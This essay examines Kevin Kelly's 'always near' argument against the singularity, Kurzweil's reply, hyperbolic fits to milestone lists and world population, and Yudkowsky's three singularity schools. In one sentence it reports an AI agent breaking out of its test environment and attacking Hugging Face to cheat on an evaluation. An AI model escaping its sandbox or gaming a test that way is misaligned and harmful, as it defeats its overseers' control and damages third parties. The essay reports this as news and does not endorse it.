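# Kevin Kelly's "The Singularity Is Always Near" and Yudkowsky's three singularity schools

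## Kelly's essay and its argument about exponential curves

A technological singularity is a proposed turning point in history that technology would bring about, usually by producing greater-than-human intelligence. Kevin Kelly attacked the idea in a 2006 essay, "The Singularity Is Always Near". He argued that exponential curves look the same from every point, so a singularity will seem to lie just ahead in any century. A year later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, pointed out that people used the word for three separate claims: that technological change accelerates, that we can't foresee the future once smarter-than-human minds exist, and that minds able to improve intelligence would set off an explosion of it. An argument against one of these claims may not apply to the others, so it matters exactly what Kelly's argument proves.

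The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function breaks down, most often because its value goes to infinity, as 1/x does at x = 0. In the technological singularity, according to the book chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), the function is the rate of progress. Most people who use the word mean something looser. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a blog post by a sceptical computer scientist, describes a moment when change becomes so fast that nobody can hope to understand its implications.

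Much of the later discussion goes back to the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper he first gave at a NASA symposium, he expected technology to create minds of greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Those minds would speed up progress, partly by creating still more intelligent ones on a shorter time scale. Vinge found the word "singularity" in a remark of John von Neumann's about ever-accelerating progress, but he thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Charles Platt had already raised a version of Kelly's complaint with him, pointing out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge responded by committing to a range of dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

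Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and forecaster, took up the word in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He argued that all kinds of information technology grow exponentially, and he put the singularity at 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes his prediction that by then people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with their machines. Kelly, writing against Kurzweil's book, gives Kurzweil's date as "about 2040".

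Kelly founded *Wired* magazine and is now its "Senior Maverick", according to the note introducing his *Training AIs to Make Art* (2022). He posted *The Singularity Is Always Near* on his blog, The Technium, and raised four objections to the idea of the singularity. First, superhuman AI would not bring the immortality Kurzweil hopes for, because selves may not be portable and intelligence alone may not defeat death quickly. Second, human minds may not be clever enough to build a mind that can itself build a cleverer one. Third, the mathematical singularity is an illusion, as any chart of exponential growth will show; the essay takes its title from this objection. Fourth, people inside a great transition cannot perceive it, because it becomes visible only after it has happened. Kelly calls this last objection the most important.

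### The always-near argument

Kelly accepts Kurzweil's exponential growth and even extends it back to the beginning of the cosmos. He then observes that an exponential curve plotted on ordinary axes seems to shoot upward near the right-hand edge, wherever the chart ends. If the singularity is that near-vertical stretch, then anyone who drew the chart, at any time, would have found a singularity about to happen. Kelly imagines Benjamin Franklin drawing it in 1800 (Franklin actually died in 1790) and someone else drawing it in 3006, with both seeing a near-vertical rise. The singularity is therefore a "traveling mirage" that moves along with the observer.

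The claim about the look of the curve is plain mathematics, and it is right. Growth is exponential when the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double, stays constant. Write

A(t) = A₀ · 2^(t/d)

where A₀ is the starting value and d the doubling time. Suppose a graph stops at year T, and whoever draws it scales the vertical axis so that the last value just fits. The height of the curve at an earlier year t, as a fraction of the full height, is then

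A(t) / A(T) = 2^(−(T − t)/d).

The starting value no longer appears, and the end date T appears only in T − t, the number of years back from the right-hand edge. Moving the end date to a later year T′ while keeping the chart the same width multiplies every number on the vertical axis by 2^((T′ − T)/d) but otherwise leaves the drawing the same.

Take a doubling time of two years and a quantity that stands at 1 in the year 2000.

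| Graph ends in | Value at the end | Value ten years earlier | Fraction of full height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 32 | 1 | 1/32 |
| 2020 | 1,024 | 32 | 1/32 |
| 2030 | 32,768 | 1,024 | 1/32 |

A quantity that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in a decade. So whatever year the chart ends, the curve stays in the bottom 3 per cent of the chart's height until ten years before the end, then climbs the other 97 per cent.

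How sheer the wall looks is also up to the person drawing it. On a square chart that covers W years, the slope at the right-hand edge is W · ln 2 / d, or roughly 0.69 times the number of doublings on the chart. With the two-year doubling time, a chart of thirty years ends at about 85 degrees to the horizontal, and a chart of four years ends at about 54. The growth is identical in both, and neither angle depends on the date. Nor does the real slope ever become infinite. An exponential has a finite value at every finite date, so in the mathematician's sense there is no singularity anywhere on it, and Kelly's word for the steep part, "asymptote", is a loose one. (He is also loose about axes. He says that an exponential makes a straight line on a log-log graph, when it does so on a graph with a logarithmic scale on the vertical axis only. The slip matters more for the chart of historical milestones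 that he goes on to attack.)

Kelly later added a set of pictures by Philip Winston, from a post titled "The Singularity is Always Steep". In the first panel, the curve of progress goes vertical thirty years out. The next panel extends the same curve by ten years, so the point that was at the top of the vertical section is now on the flat part, with a new vertical section to its right. Each further extension has the same effect. With a two-year doubling time, a point at the top of the original chart would be at 1/32 of the chart's height after a ten-year extension and at less than a thousandth after twenty years, which is probably less than the thickness of the line. The last panel uses a logarithmic vertical scale, where every doubling takes up the same distance, so the curve becomes a straight slope. Kelly comments that any point along an exponential curve is a singularity, and says of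 the singularity, "In other words, it is meaningless".

Kelly's charts show that the shape of an exponential curve doesn't single out any date, though they don't establish his larger conclusion. The point about shape matters because people do argue from it. Kurzweil's own book, for example, describes a "knee of the curve" beyond which growth becomes explosive. An exponential has no knee, and where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the chart. Anyone who looks at the steep right-hand edge and infers that something is about to happen is therefore relying on the choice of scale.

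To reach "meaningless," Kelly also needs the premise that a singularity can only be a feature of the curve's shape. He comes close to stating it when he says that if you define the singularity as the near-vertical part of the curve, it is near at every end point. But one can define it differently. In an old puzzle, water lilies double in number every day and cover a pond on the thirtieth day, so the pond is still half clear on the twenty-ninth. Nothing in the curve's shape marks the thirtieth day, but the date is meaningful because that is when the pond is full. Vinge's definition also refers to an event rather than a shape. Whether a mind more intelligent than any human exists by a given year does not depend on how the axes are drawn.

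### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil replied within months in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, published on 3 May 2006. He concedes the mathematical point that "an exponential looks the same everywhere". He says he had in mind the event horizon around a black hole, past which it is hard to see, rather than a place where anything becomes infinite. He claims that smooth growth is "nonetheless explosive once the curve reaches transformative levels".

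Kelly's example is the early internet. When the Arpanet, the research network from which the internet grew, went from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, 40,000 and then 80,000, only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later the network went from 10 million nodes to 20, 40 and then 80 million. Both periods consist of three doublings and look the same on a logarithmic plot, but the second added 70 million nodes rather than 70,000, and it changed how ordinary people lived.

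As a reply to the claim that the singularity is *always* near, this works. Pick a level L, and an exponential reaches it at

t* = d · log₂(L / A₀),

which is a fixed date as long as the growth holds up. (Kurzweil accepts that one has to check this, since the technology behind a trend may saturate.) The date does not retreat as observers approach it. Franklin, with a level in hand, would have calculated that he was a long way off, and he would have been right, however steep his chart looked.

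But somebody has to choose L, because the curve does not determine it. The Arpanet example is less helpful than it seems, because Kurzweil never says how large the network was when it became transformative. If the answer lies somewhere between 80,000 and 80 million nodes, the range spans a factor of a thousand, or ten doublings. At the pace of his example, that leaves ten years of uncertainty even in hindsight.

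For AI, he does give a reason for the level he chooses. He estimates that functionally recreating all the regions of the human brain would take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and he uses the higher figure to be safe. The estimate can be doubted, and he says himself that it covers only the hardware, but it is a claim about brains that could be right or wrong. The predicted date is also fairly insensitive to errors in the level, L, because it depends on the logarithm of L. A hundredfold error moves the date by 6.6 doublings, which is about thirteen years if the doubling time is two years and under seven if it is one.

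However, 2045 is the date of the billionfold gain, not of that crossing. A billion is about thirty doublings, and Kurzweil could as easily have chosen a million, which is about twenty, or a trillion, which is about forty. Those choices would move the singularity a decade earlier or later if the doubling time is one year, and two decades if it is two years. Nothing in the growth of computing favours the billion. Kurzweil's reply therefore restores a datable event where there is an independent reason to care about a particular level, as there may be with the power of a brain, but for 2045 it restores only a threshold he chose. He seems half to accept this, since he ends by agreeing that "the singularity is not a discrete event". That is consistent with naming a year, because one can date the crossing of a threshold without supposing that anything sudden happens there.

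### The essay since 2006

Kelly still holds to the argument. Kelly (2026) mentions in *Over the long term, the future is decided by optimists* that he sometimes reposts old Technium essays on his Substack newsletter, and he reissued this one in early 2026. The text on The Technium is almost unchanged, including Winston's pictures, but it has a new headnote. In it, Kelly says he is reposting the piece because people still believe they are in the middle of a singularity, while he thinks the singularity is "an ongoing illusion" and is "always near, and never comes". The curves can't support a claim as strong as "never comes", as the lily pond example shows. Kelly also allows in the note that the "shift point" may already have passed, which draws more on his objection about imperceptible transitions than on his mathematics. In the comments under the reissue, he conceded that a sudden phase transition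 could come any day.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, opens his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". His description of progress would fit Winston's panels. The curve "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". He says that wonders become routine, and invites readers to compare how the AI of 2025 would have sounded in 2020 with what the five years in between were actually like.

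Kelly infers from the smooth curve that the singularity never arrives, while Altman uses the same curve in an essay announcing that it has begun. The curve cannot settle which is right, because if it always looks vertical ahead, the fact that it looked vertical in 2025 is no evidence that 2025 was special. Altman uses the curve mainly to reassure readers, by explaining why a takeoff would feel manageable to the people living through it. He bases his claim that one has started on systems that are smarter than people in many ways, scientists who report being two or three times as productive as before, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. These are claims about levels, and each could be false even if the curve were just as smooth.

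Altman has since gone further, saying in a July 2026 podcast interview, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). A week earlier, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was not enough, because a singularity would also require AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself, and these models were still trying to complete a task that people had given them. The two men disagree about where the threshold for a singularity lies, a question that Kurzweil's reply left open, and neither appeals to the shape of a graph.

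Kelly now agrees with Altman's statement but has not given up his own. "We are already in the Singularity," he told Nils Gilman on the Futurology podcast, according to an essay by Nathan Gardels of *Noema* magazine that the blog (Roughly) Daily reposted. Gardels takes him to mean a gradual fusion of people and machines that is already under way and never crosses a threshold.

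## The chart of historical milestones

Kelly's point about curves holds for exponentials, but the main exhibit in his essay is a different kind of chart, "Countdown to Singularity", from Kurzweil's book. Each point is a milestone in the history of life or technology. Its horizontal position shows how many years ago the milestone happened, and its height shows how many years passed before the next one. The chart is a log-log plot, meaning both axes run in powers of ten, so billions of years and single decades fit on one page.

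The points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present. The dates behind a related chart in the same book, which Kurzweil took from a list by Theodore Modis, show why. On that list, the time from one milestone to the next is usually about half the age of the earlier one.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years until the next milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life on Earth | 4 billion | 2 billion |
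| First multicellular life | 1 billion | 570 million |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,093 |
| Wheel and writing | 4,907 | 2,470 |
| Industrial Revolution | 225 | 125 |
| Modern physics, radio, the car | 100 | 50 |

Kevin Drum, a blogger who accepted Kurzweil's forecast of intelligent machines, objected to the chart in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005). He wrote that it "cheats" because it stops about thirty years earlier. When he extended the line to the previous month, it implied that major inventions should be arriving about a week apart. Kelly reproduced the extended chart on The Technium and argued that if the line is straight throughout, a singularity must have seemed to be happening "RIGHT NOW" from almost any point along it. Kelly's imagined Franklin of 1800 would have seen one, and so would someone drawing the chart when the first cities appeared.

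Kurzweil objected to both men. He told Drum by email that a log-log plot "cannot go into the future" because its time axis is logarithmic. Each equal step to the right divides the years remaining before the present by ten, from 100 to 10 to 1 to 0.1, so the axis never reaches the present. A straight line extended through the points will therefore reach gaps of weeks, then hours, then seconds, whatever is happening in the world. Kurzweil told Kelly that the extension was "utterly invalid". He thought a straight line could be extended only when the time axis is linear, and he pointed to another chart in his book that uses a linear time axis to plot the adoption times of communication technologies.

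Kurzweil was right about the ruler, and the charge of cheating was also unfair. A milestone can go on the chart only once the next one has happened, so if milestones come every few decades, the last few decades have to be blank. But his defence reduces the chart to a modest claim. He told Kelly that its only point is that there has been acceleration, which is less than he implied by calling it a countdown.

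### A hyperbola, not an exponential

Kelly was mistaken about exponentials on log-log plots, and Kurzweil made much the same mistake when he described the acceleration on his chart as exponential. If the rate of milestones had doubled every fifty years, the curve would level off well before the present. Less than one doubling would fit into the last forty years, yet a log-log plot gives the stretch from ten years ago to one year ago as much width as the stretch from ten thousand years ago to one thousand. A straight line on these axes means a power law, and in this case the gap between milestones is simply proportional to the time left before some end date.

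Growth of this kind is hyperbolic. The rate at time t is

rate = C / (T − t)

where C is a constant and T a fixed date. The rate doubles whenever the remaining time, T − t, halves. With 100 years left, that takes 50 years. The next doubling takes 25, the one after it 12.5, and the whole endless series adds up to 100 years. The remaining time therefore always equals two current doubling times, and at T the formula reaches infinity, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

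This partly resembles Kelly's mirage, because an observer who measured distance in doublings would find the singularity equally close in every century. But T is a fixed calendar date, so the number of years left before it shrinks. Yakovenko (2025) draws the same contrast in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, noting that hyperbolic growth singles out a particular moment in time, while exponential growth does not.

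Kurzweil's chart counts years back from the present, so a straight line on it is a hyperbola with T set to the present. Drum drew the line straight to the chart's edge, which assumed the result he then read off it. Kurzweil's rule against extending such plots is too strict, however. One can extend a hyperbola by first estimating T from the data, though this doesn't show that the trend will last.

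Andrey Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective. A Re-analysis*, did so. He could not trace the data behind the version that Drum extended, so he used the sister chart, with Modis's 27 milestones. He turned each gap into a rate by dividing one year by it, and looked for the curve that fitted best. It was

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

in milestones per year, with an R² of 0.999, which means that the formula accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variation in the rates. An exponential curve fitted far worse.

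That figure is less impressive than it sounds because the gaps range from 45 years to 6 billion. Over such a range, on a logarithmic scale, a formula can be well off on individual points and still get a nearly perfect R². For example, the formula gives a gap of about 1.1 million years after the first stone tools, while Modis's figure is 1.6 million. The evidence for the date is weaker still, because the date depends heavily on a single gap, the 45 years between the milestone that includes the transistor and the structure of DNA and the one that includes the internet. If T were moved to 2000, the year that Modis took as the present, the formula would give 24 years for that gap and hardly change the older ones, and R² would fall only to 0.998. Modis's dates support a hyperbola, but they are only weak evidence for a singularity in 2029 rather than 2000.

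Korotayev does not expect an explosion in 2029. He reads the date as a sign that the trend must break, and thinks the slowdown began decades ago, as it did for world population, which had followed a curve of the same form. The studies he cites for a slowdown in technology date from 2020 or earlier, so they don't cover the AI systems built since. In a 2025 article, however, he, Akaev and Ilyin put the probability close to one that human-level AI will arrive by 2027–2029, and with it an era of technological singularity.

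### What Franklin would have seen

Korotayev's formula provides a check on Kelly's claim about Franklin. The expected gap between milestones in year t is (2029 − t)/2.054 years. This is 598 years in 800, 160 in 1700 and about 111 in 1800. The table compares these gaps with those on a straight line aimed at 1800, which Kelly thinks Franklin would have drawn.

| Years before 1800 | Gap from Korotayev's formula | Gap on a straight line aimed at 1800 |
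|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,980 years | 4,869 years |
| 1,000 | 598 years | 487 years |
| 100 | 160 years | 49 years |
| 10 | 116 years | 5 years |
| 1 | 112 years | 6 months |

The true plot and the straight line agree far back in time, because 229 years make little difference to an interval of ten thousand. They diverge closer to 1800, where the true plot flattens out at a little over a century between milestones while the straight line falls towards zero. Using this formula, a competent Franklin would have concluded that the singularity was more than two hundred years away. Drum's extension fails in the same way, since the formula gives a gap of about eleven years for September 2005 rather than a week.

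But Kelly's conclusion has a better defence than his own. The gap after an event on a list can't be longer than the time from that event to the end of the list. Someone writing in 1800 can't record a 160-year gap that started in 1700. If history had followed Korotayev's formula exactly, the last milestone Franklin could have plotted would have fallen around 1583, with a gap of 217 years ending in 1800. A straight line aimed at 1800 would have given a gap of 106 years at that point, so he could have noticed the start of the bend, but he couldn't have seen the flat stretch.

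Franklin would probably not have left the last two centuries blank, either. People list recent events more densely than old ones, and he could easily have found milestones in his own lifetime. Modis puts the steam engine and the American and French revolutions into one entry, and modern physics, radio, electricity, the car and the aeroplane into another, yet he gives the first orangutan an entry nearly to itself. Someone in 1800 might well have made the steam engine and each revolution separate milestones. If the density of events on a list is inversely proportional to their age, the list will produce a hyperbola with its singularity at the date of writing, whether or not anything has accelerated. Kelly's effect would then apply after all to a list written in 1800 or at any other time.

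Actual calculations show some sign of this. Korotayev traces the earliest such calculation from human history to Henry Adams, who in 1909 put the singularity in 1921 by one version of his sums and in 2025 by another. Alexander Panov, a Russian physicist, compiled his own list of milestones and calculated a singularity in 2004, first presenting his results in 2003. Korotayev's method gives 2027 for the same list. Since the date can fall close to the compiler's own time under one method and a generation later under another, it is hard to rule out that the compiler's position in time influences the result.

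Korotayev himself had "serious doubts" about how Modis and Panov chose and dated their milestones. He was persuaded because the two men worked independently, from sources that did not overlap, and produced quite different lists that fit nearly the same formula. This rules out copying and makes a quirk of either compiler an unlikely explanation, but the two could still have shared a bias, and both were looking back from about the year 2000.

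This bias is usually called the Weber–Fechner effect, after the law of perception that people judge differences in proportion to the size of what they are judging. In history, it makes a recent decade seem long and an ancient one negligible. Korotayev (2020), in *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, grants that the effect can produce hyperbolic lists, but concludes that real acceleration is the main explanation for these two lists. He also reports a correlation of 0.997 between world population and the rate of milestones on the human part of Panov's list, and suggests as a mechanism that more people means more inventors. However, any two quantities that climb steeply towards the present will correlate strongly. Population is more useful as a separate test of acceleration, because a count of people does not depend on which events a historian finds memorable.

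### The population equation of 1960

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, had already fitted a hyperbola to world population. Standard models assumed that crowding slows growth. The three argued that humans are different because they communicate and can form coalitions against nature, so that a larger population might grow faster per head. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and obtained

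N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

with a typical error of 7 per cent. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is practically the simple hyperbola, and the doubling time is again about half the time remaining. The year 2026.87 corresponds to 13 November 2026, the date in their title. The precision was a joke, as Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The day was von Foerster's birthday, and the fit had a margin of five and a half years either way.

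The paper also contains a thought experiment similar to Kelly's, published 46 years before his essay. According to von Foerster and colleagues, Charlemagne could have used the equation and the evidence of his own day to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Napoleon's position is almost the same as Franklin's in Kelly's essay, because the curve would have shown him a singularity about two centuries away.

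Better data complicate this history. Using estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023, Yakovenko finds that population followed a slower curve until about 1700, with a singularity in the year 3130. Growth then switched to a much faster hyperbola, with a singularity in 2030, a change Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. On his figures, a forecast made in Charlemagne's or Elizabeth's time would have given a date eleven centuries later than 2030. The predicted date moved only once, when the trend itself changed, and it moved closer, whereas Kelly's argument implies that it would keep receding.

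The 1960 equation forecast population well for a few decades. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, points out that it implied a doubling time for world population of five years in 2016 and only six months in late 2025, and finds that the equation held only until the 1990s. Korotayev puts the start of the divergence in the early 1970s, and Yakovenko dates the slowdown to after 2000. They disagree mostly about how large a gap counts as a divergence. On Yakovenko's fitted curves, population was already about a tenth below the pure hyperbola in 1970 and nearly 30 per cent below it in 1998. He suggests that growth reached a natural limit, because it cannot keep accelerating once the growth time has shrunk to about a human lifespan.

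Von Foerster probably didn't expect anything else. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, stresses how tongue-in-cheek von Foerster's paper was. The subtitle of von Foerster's paper makes the prediction conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years, and its last pages propose a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism for holding population steady by roughly halving the birth rate.

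November 13, 2026 passed without incident. By then the equation had been useless for decades. For mid-2023 it gives a population of about 54 billion, while the World Bank's figure is 8.06 billion. Yakovenko now expects population to peak at 8.23 billion in 2030, while the United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s.

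## Yudkowsky's three schools and which of them Kelly's essay meets

Kelly, Drum, Kurzweil and Korotayev were all arguing about curves, but many people use "singularity" to mean something else. Yudkowsky tried to sort the different meanings into three schools in *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), a post for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI research group then called the Singularity Institute. He gave each school a modest core claim and a strong claim that goes well beyond it.

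| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so we can date new technologies, AI included, with fair precision | Ray Kurzweil, Alvin Toffler (with a question mark), John Smart |
| Event horizon | Technology will shortly improve on human intelligence, and the future after that will differ in kind | Nobody can know what a smarter mind would do without being as smart, so that future is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
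| Intelligence explosion | Minds that technology has made smarter can use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still | The loop runs away at the speed of transistors rather than neurons, and reaches superintelligence before it hits physical limits | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky himself |

Toffler wrote the 1970 bestseller *Future Shock*, and Smart is a futurist. Good was a statistician who argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines.

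Yudkowsky's scheme simplifies Vinge's view. Yudkowsky credits Vinge with coining the word "singularity" and treats the event horizon as its original meaning, but von Neumann had used the word earlier. Vinge's 1993 paper also describes Good's feedback loop as well as the limit on foresight. Vinge wrote that ordinary acceleration without superhuman minds would only bring "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

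### How the claims fit together

Yudkowsky says that the strong claims tend to contradict one another, while the core claims support one another. If technology speeds up its own progress, it will improve on human intelligence sooner. If the improved minds then keep improving themselves, that would explain why the future should be so strange. But none of the core claims implies the others. Progress could be slow for a century and still end in a machine that improves itself, or computers could keep getting faster for decades without anyone learning how to build a mind.

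As an example of a contradiction, he describes someone who extends Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to the year 2099. From 2007, that is 46 doublings, or a factor of about 70 trillion. Nobody can make this forecast if the strong event-horizon view is right, because we can't predict what smarter minds will decide to build. The forecast is too low if the strong intelligence-explosion view is right, because the designers will think faster than humans.

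Forecasting from curves conflicts with the event horizon school only for the period after smarter-than-human minds exist. A forecaster could use curves to date their arrival without predicting what comes next, but Kurzweil also predicts what comes next. In his reply to Kelly, he expects people to work out the principles of the human brain within about twenty years, so 2045, his date for the billionfold gain, is well past the horizon.

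Dated forecasts clash with the intelligence-explosion school over timescale. Suppose Moore's law has a doubling time of two years only because of the speed of human thought, and minds a thousand times faster take over the work. The doubling time would drop to about eighteen hours. Moore's law would then no longer hold in its present form in 2099, but progress could still follow a smooth curve. It could follow a hyperbola, for example, whose doubling time keeps shrinking. A forecaster who used that curve could agree with much of the intelligence-explosion school's view.

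Yudkowsky's example leaves out the remaining pair, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion, whose strong claims contradict each other most directly. The intelligence explosion claim, that minds will surge to superintelligence before they hit physical limits, is a prediction about the world after smarter-than-human intelligence. If that world is *absolutely* unpredictable, as the strong event horizon claim holds, nobody can know this.

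Yudkowsky saves his scorn for a fourth meaning, which he calls "Apocalyptism", the notion that something huge but unspecified will happen and that the people expecting it follow a geek religion. He blames it on readers who have seen "a blog post about a newspaper article about the Singularity". Kelly comes close to this on The Technium when he compares the singularity to the Rapture, when believers, in some Christian teaching, rise bodily into heaven without dying. The comparison has some force against Kurzweil's hope of living just long enough to become immortal. But a forecast can resemble a religious hope and still be true, and immortality is not part of any of the three core claims.

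Yudkowsky also wants a school to have premises and a conclusion. The Extropians, a futurist movement, once defined the singularity as the "Inflection Point", the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. An S-shaped curve does have such a point, and Kelly's argument about exponentials doesn't show that it is an illusion. Yudkowsky objects that nothing interesting follows from it. The same is true of Kelly's own definition, the near-vertical part of an exponential. Kelly and Yudkowsky would agree that a singularity of this kind is empty, but Kelly concludes that the whole idea is meaningless, while Yudkowsky would reject only the definition.

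Thorstad (2024), a philosopher who doubts that any intelligence explosion is coming, uses a different scheme in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He follows a 2012 analysis by Eden and colleagues, in which a singularity hypothesis consists of a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. For Thorstad, the quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents, and the discontinuity is the point beyond which human fate depends largely on how people interact with those agents. Some advocates he cites think reaching that point would take machines a hundred to a thousand times as intelligent as a human, and one imagines a machine as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

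Thorstad points out that "accelerating" is ambiguous. An exponential accelerates in absolute terms, because each year adds more than the last, but its percentage growth rate never changes. Exponential growth can also be slow. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, while a quantity that doubles every two years grows that much in twenty. Kelly's argument depends on the constant percentage rate, so it addresses the kind of growth but not the other two parts of the hypothesis. In particular, the discontinuity is in history and need not appear in the curve, since machines could come to decide what happens, in place of people, even if intelligence rose smoothly. Kelly reasons instead that if intelligence has always been improving itself smoothly, there is no discontinuity to map.

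### Where the always-near argument lands

Yudkowsky's post doesn't mention Kelly, but its distinction suggests a reply to the always-near argument, that only one of the three schools needs exponential curves. Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* brought the intelligence explosion to a wide audience, says at the start that the book is not about exponential growth. According to its wiki, LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, mostly uses "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion.

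Within the accelerating change school, Kelly's argument applies to the strong claim, and even there it refutes only dates inferred from a curve's steepness. Yudkowsky writes of technologies crossing "key thresholds", and those crossings can have dates, as the exchange with Kurzweil showed.

Kelly argues against the singularity because an exponential curve looks the same from every point. If anything, this sameness strengthens the core claim that linear intuitions about change are always unreliable. With a two-year doubling time, the next ten years will add 32 times as much as the last ten, whatever the starting year. People who expect the coming decade to bring about as much change as the past one will therefore be wrong by the same factor in every generation. Kelly doesn't dispute this, since he also thinks that life and technology are accelerating.

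Kelly's doubt about whether human minds are clever enough to build cleverer ones is an objection to the intelligence explosion, not to charts. His objection about immortality also became an argument against that school. In late 2008 he published a critique of "thinkism", his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argued that a superhuman AI would still have to run experiments. Nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism, he wrote, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. He concluded that the singularity would be "always 'near' but never arriving". *Think Twice* (2013), a reply that quotes him at length, treats the dispute as one about the intelligence explosion.

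Kelly repeats his 2006 slogan but gives a different reason for it. The singularity now recedes because super-AI arrives without immediately bringing what people expected from it, such as immortality. This is a better objection to the speed in the strong claim than any he draws from curves. *Think Twice* answers that an AI could run experiments in parallel and choose them better, so that ten might do the work of a thousand. It offers this only as a possibility, and neither it nor Kelly estimates how much research time is spent waiting. If unavoidable waiting takes up a tenth of research time, even infinitely fast thought would make research at most ten times faster.

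### Transitions seen from inside

Kelly's most important objection is that nobody can perceive a great transition from within. He illustrates this with the brain. A single neuron could never imagine a mind, and to that neuron the growth from a few neurons to an alert mind would seem like a slow, continuous gathering of neurons. He also retells a friend's story about cavemen around a fire 100,000 years ago. One of them realises that they are *talking* and tries to tell the others, who suspect he has been drinking. Esther Dyson, a technology investor, told Kelly that people have a similar experience every day when they wake. Afterwards they understand what happened, but in the dream they didn't know that they could wake. Kelly therefore expects life to seem ordinary over the next hundred years while something new forms.

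Kelly mostly agrees with the event horizon school, though his argument may look like a rebuttal of it. Vinge's claim is about foresight. He wrote that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate. Kelly accepts that wall when he calls the mind unimaginable to neurons. He denies that people will feel a bump as they pass through it, but the school's core claim doesn't require one. The black hole analogy also fits his view, because on the standard view an astronaut falling through the horizon of a very large black hole would notice nothing special at the crossing.

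His objection does conflict with the strong claim of the intelligence explosion, since a surge to superintelligence would hardly leave life looking ordinary for a century. But his examples assume the slowness that he needs to prove. Language and writing developed over many generations, so nobody could remember the world before and compare. A neuron notices nothing at any speed. If machines went from human level to far beyond it in three years, most people alive would remember what things had been like, and I. J. Good's school expects something of that sort. Whether a transition is perceptible depends largely on how fast it goes, and the speed is what the two sides disagree about. (One of the cavemen does notice, after all.)

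The objection also applies to Kelly's statement to Nils Gilman that we are already in the Singularity. If people inside a transition can't recognise it, Kelly had no basis for saying this, unless he thinks we have come out at the new level.

### Foreseeing what a smarter mind will do

The argument for the strong event-horizon claim comes from chess. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. To know where it would move, you would have to play at its level. By the same reasoning, you could know what a superhuman intelligence would do only if you were at least as intelligent. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents this as a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

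This does not prove the strong claim. At most it shows that people can't predict every decision exactly, and Yampolskiy himself allows that they may still do better than chance. Some decisions can still be predicted exactly. For example, a beginner can predict Deep Blue's move whenever only one is legal.

Yudkowsky set a more interesting limit on the argument in *Belief in Intelligence*, a post from October 2008. He imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell their play apart, so he would guess the same next move for either of them. But because he believes Kasparov is the better player, he can predict that the game will end in one of the many positions that count as a win for Kasparov. In another example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he can predict that they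 will arrive, even without knowing where they started. He only needs to know that his friend wants to get him there, plans well enough and knows the city.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes the same point about Deep Blue. Its programmers couldn't predict its exact moves because it played better than they did, but they knew it would try to win. As a program becomes more intelligent, observers become more sure of the outcome even though they are less sure of what the program will do.

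That refutes "absolutely unpredictable". Still, the examples make prediction look easier than it would be with a superhuman AI, because the rules of chess define winning and the passenger knows where he is going. A passenger who doesn't know the destination can't predict it from the driver's skill. Yampolskiy notes that in most real cases people may know an AI's goal only in abstract terms, such as making the world better, or may not know it precisely. Some forecasts might be possible even then. He quotes a 1998 comment on Vinge in which Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, presumably because more resources help with almost any goal. Such a forecast is consistent with the core claim, since that future would certainly differ in kind from the present.

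### Kurzweil and Kelly between the schools

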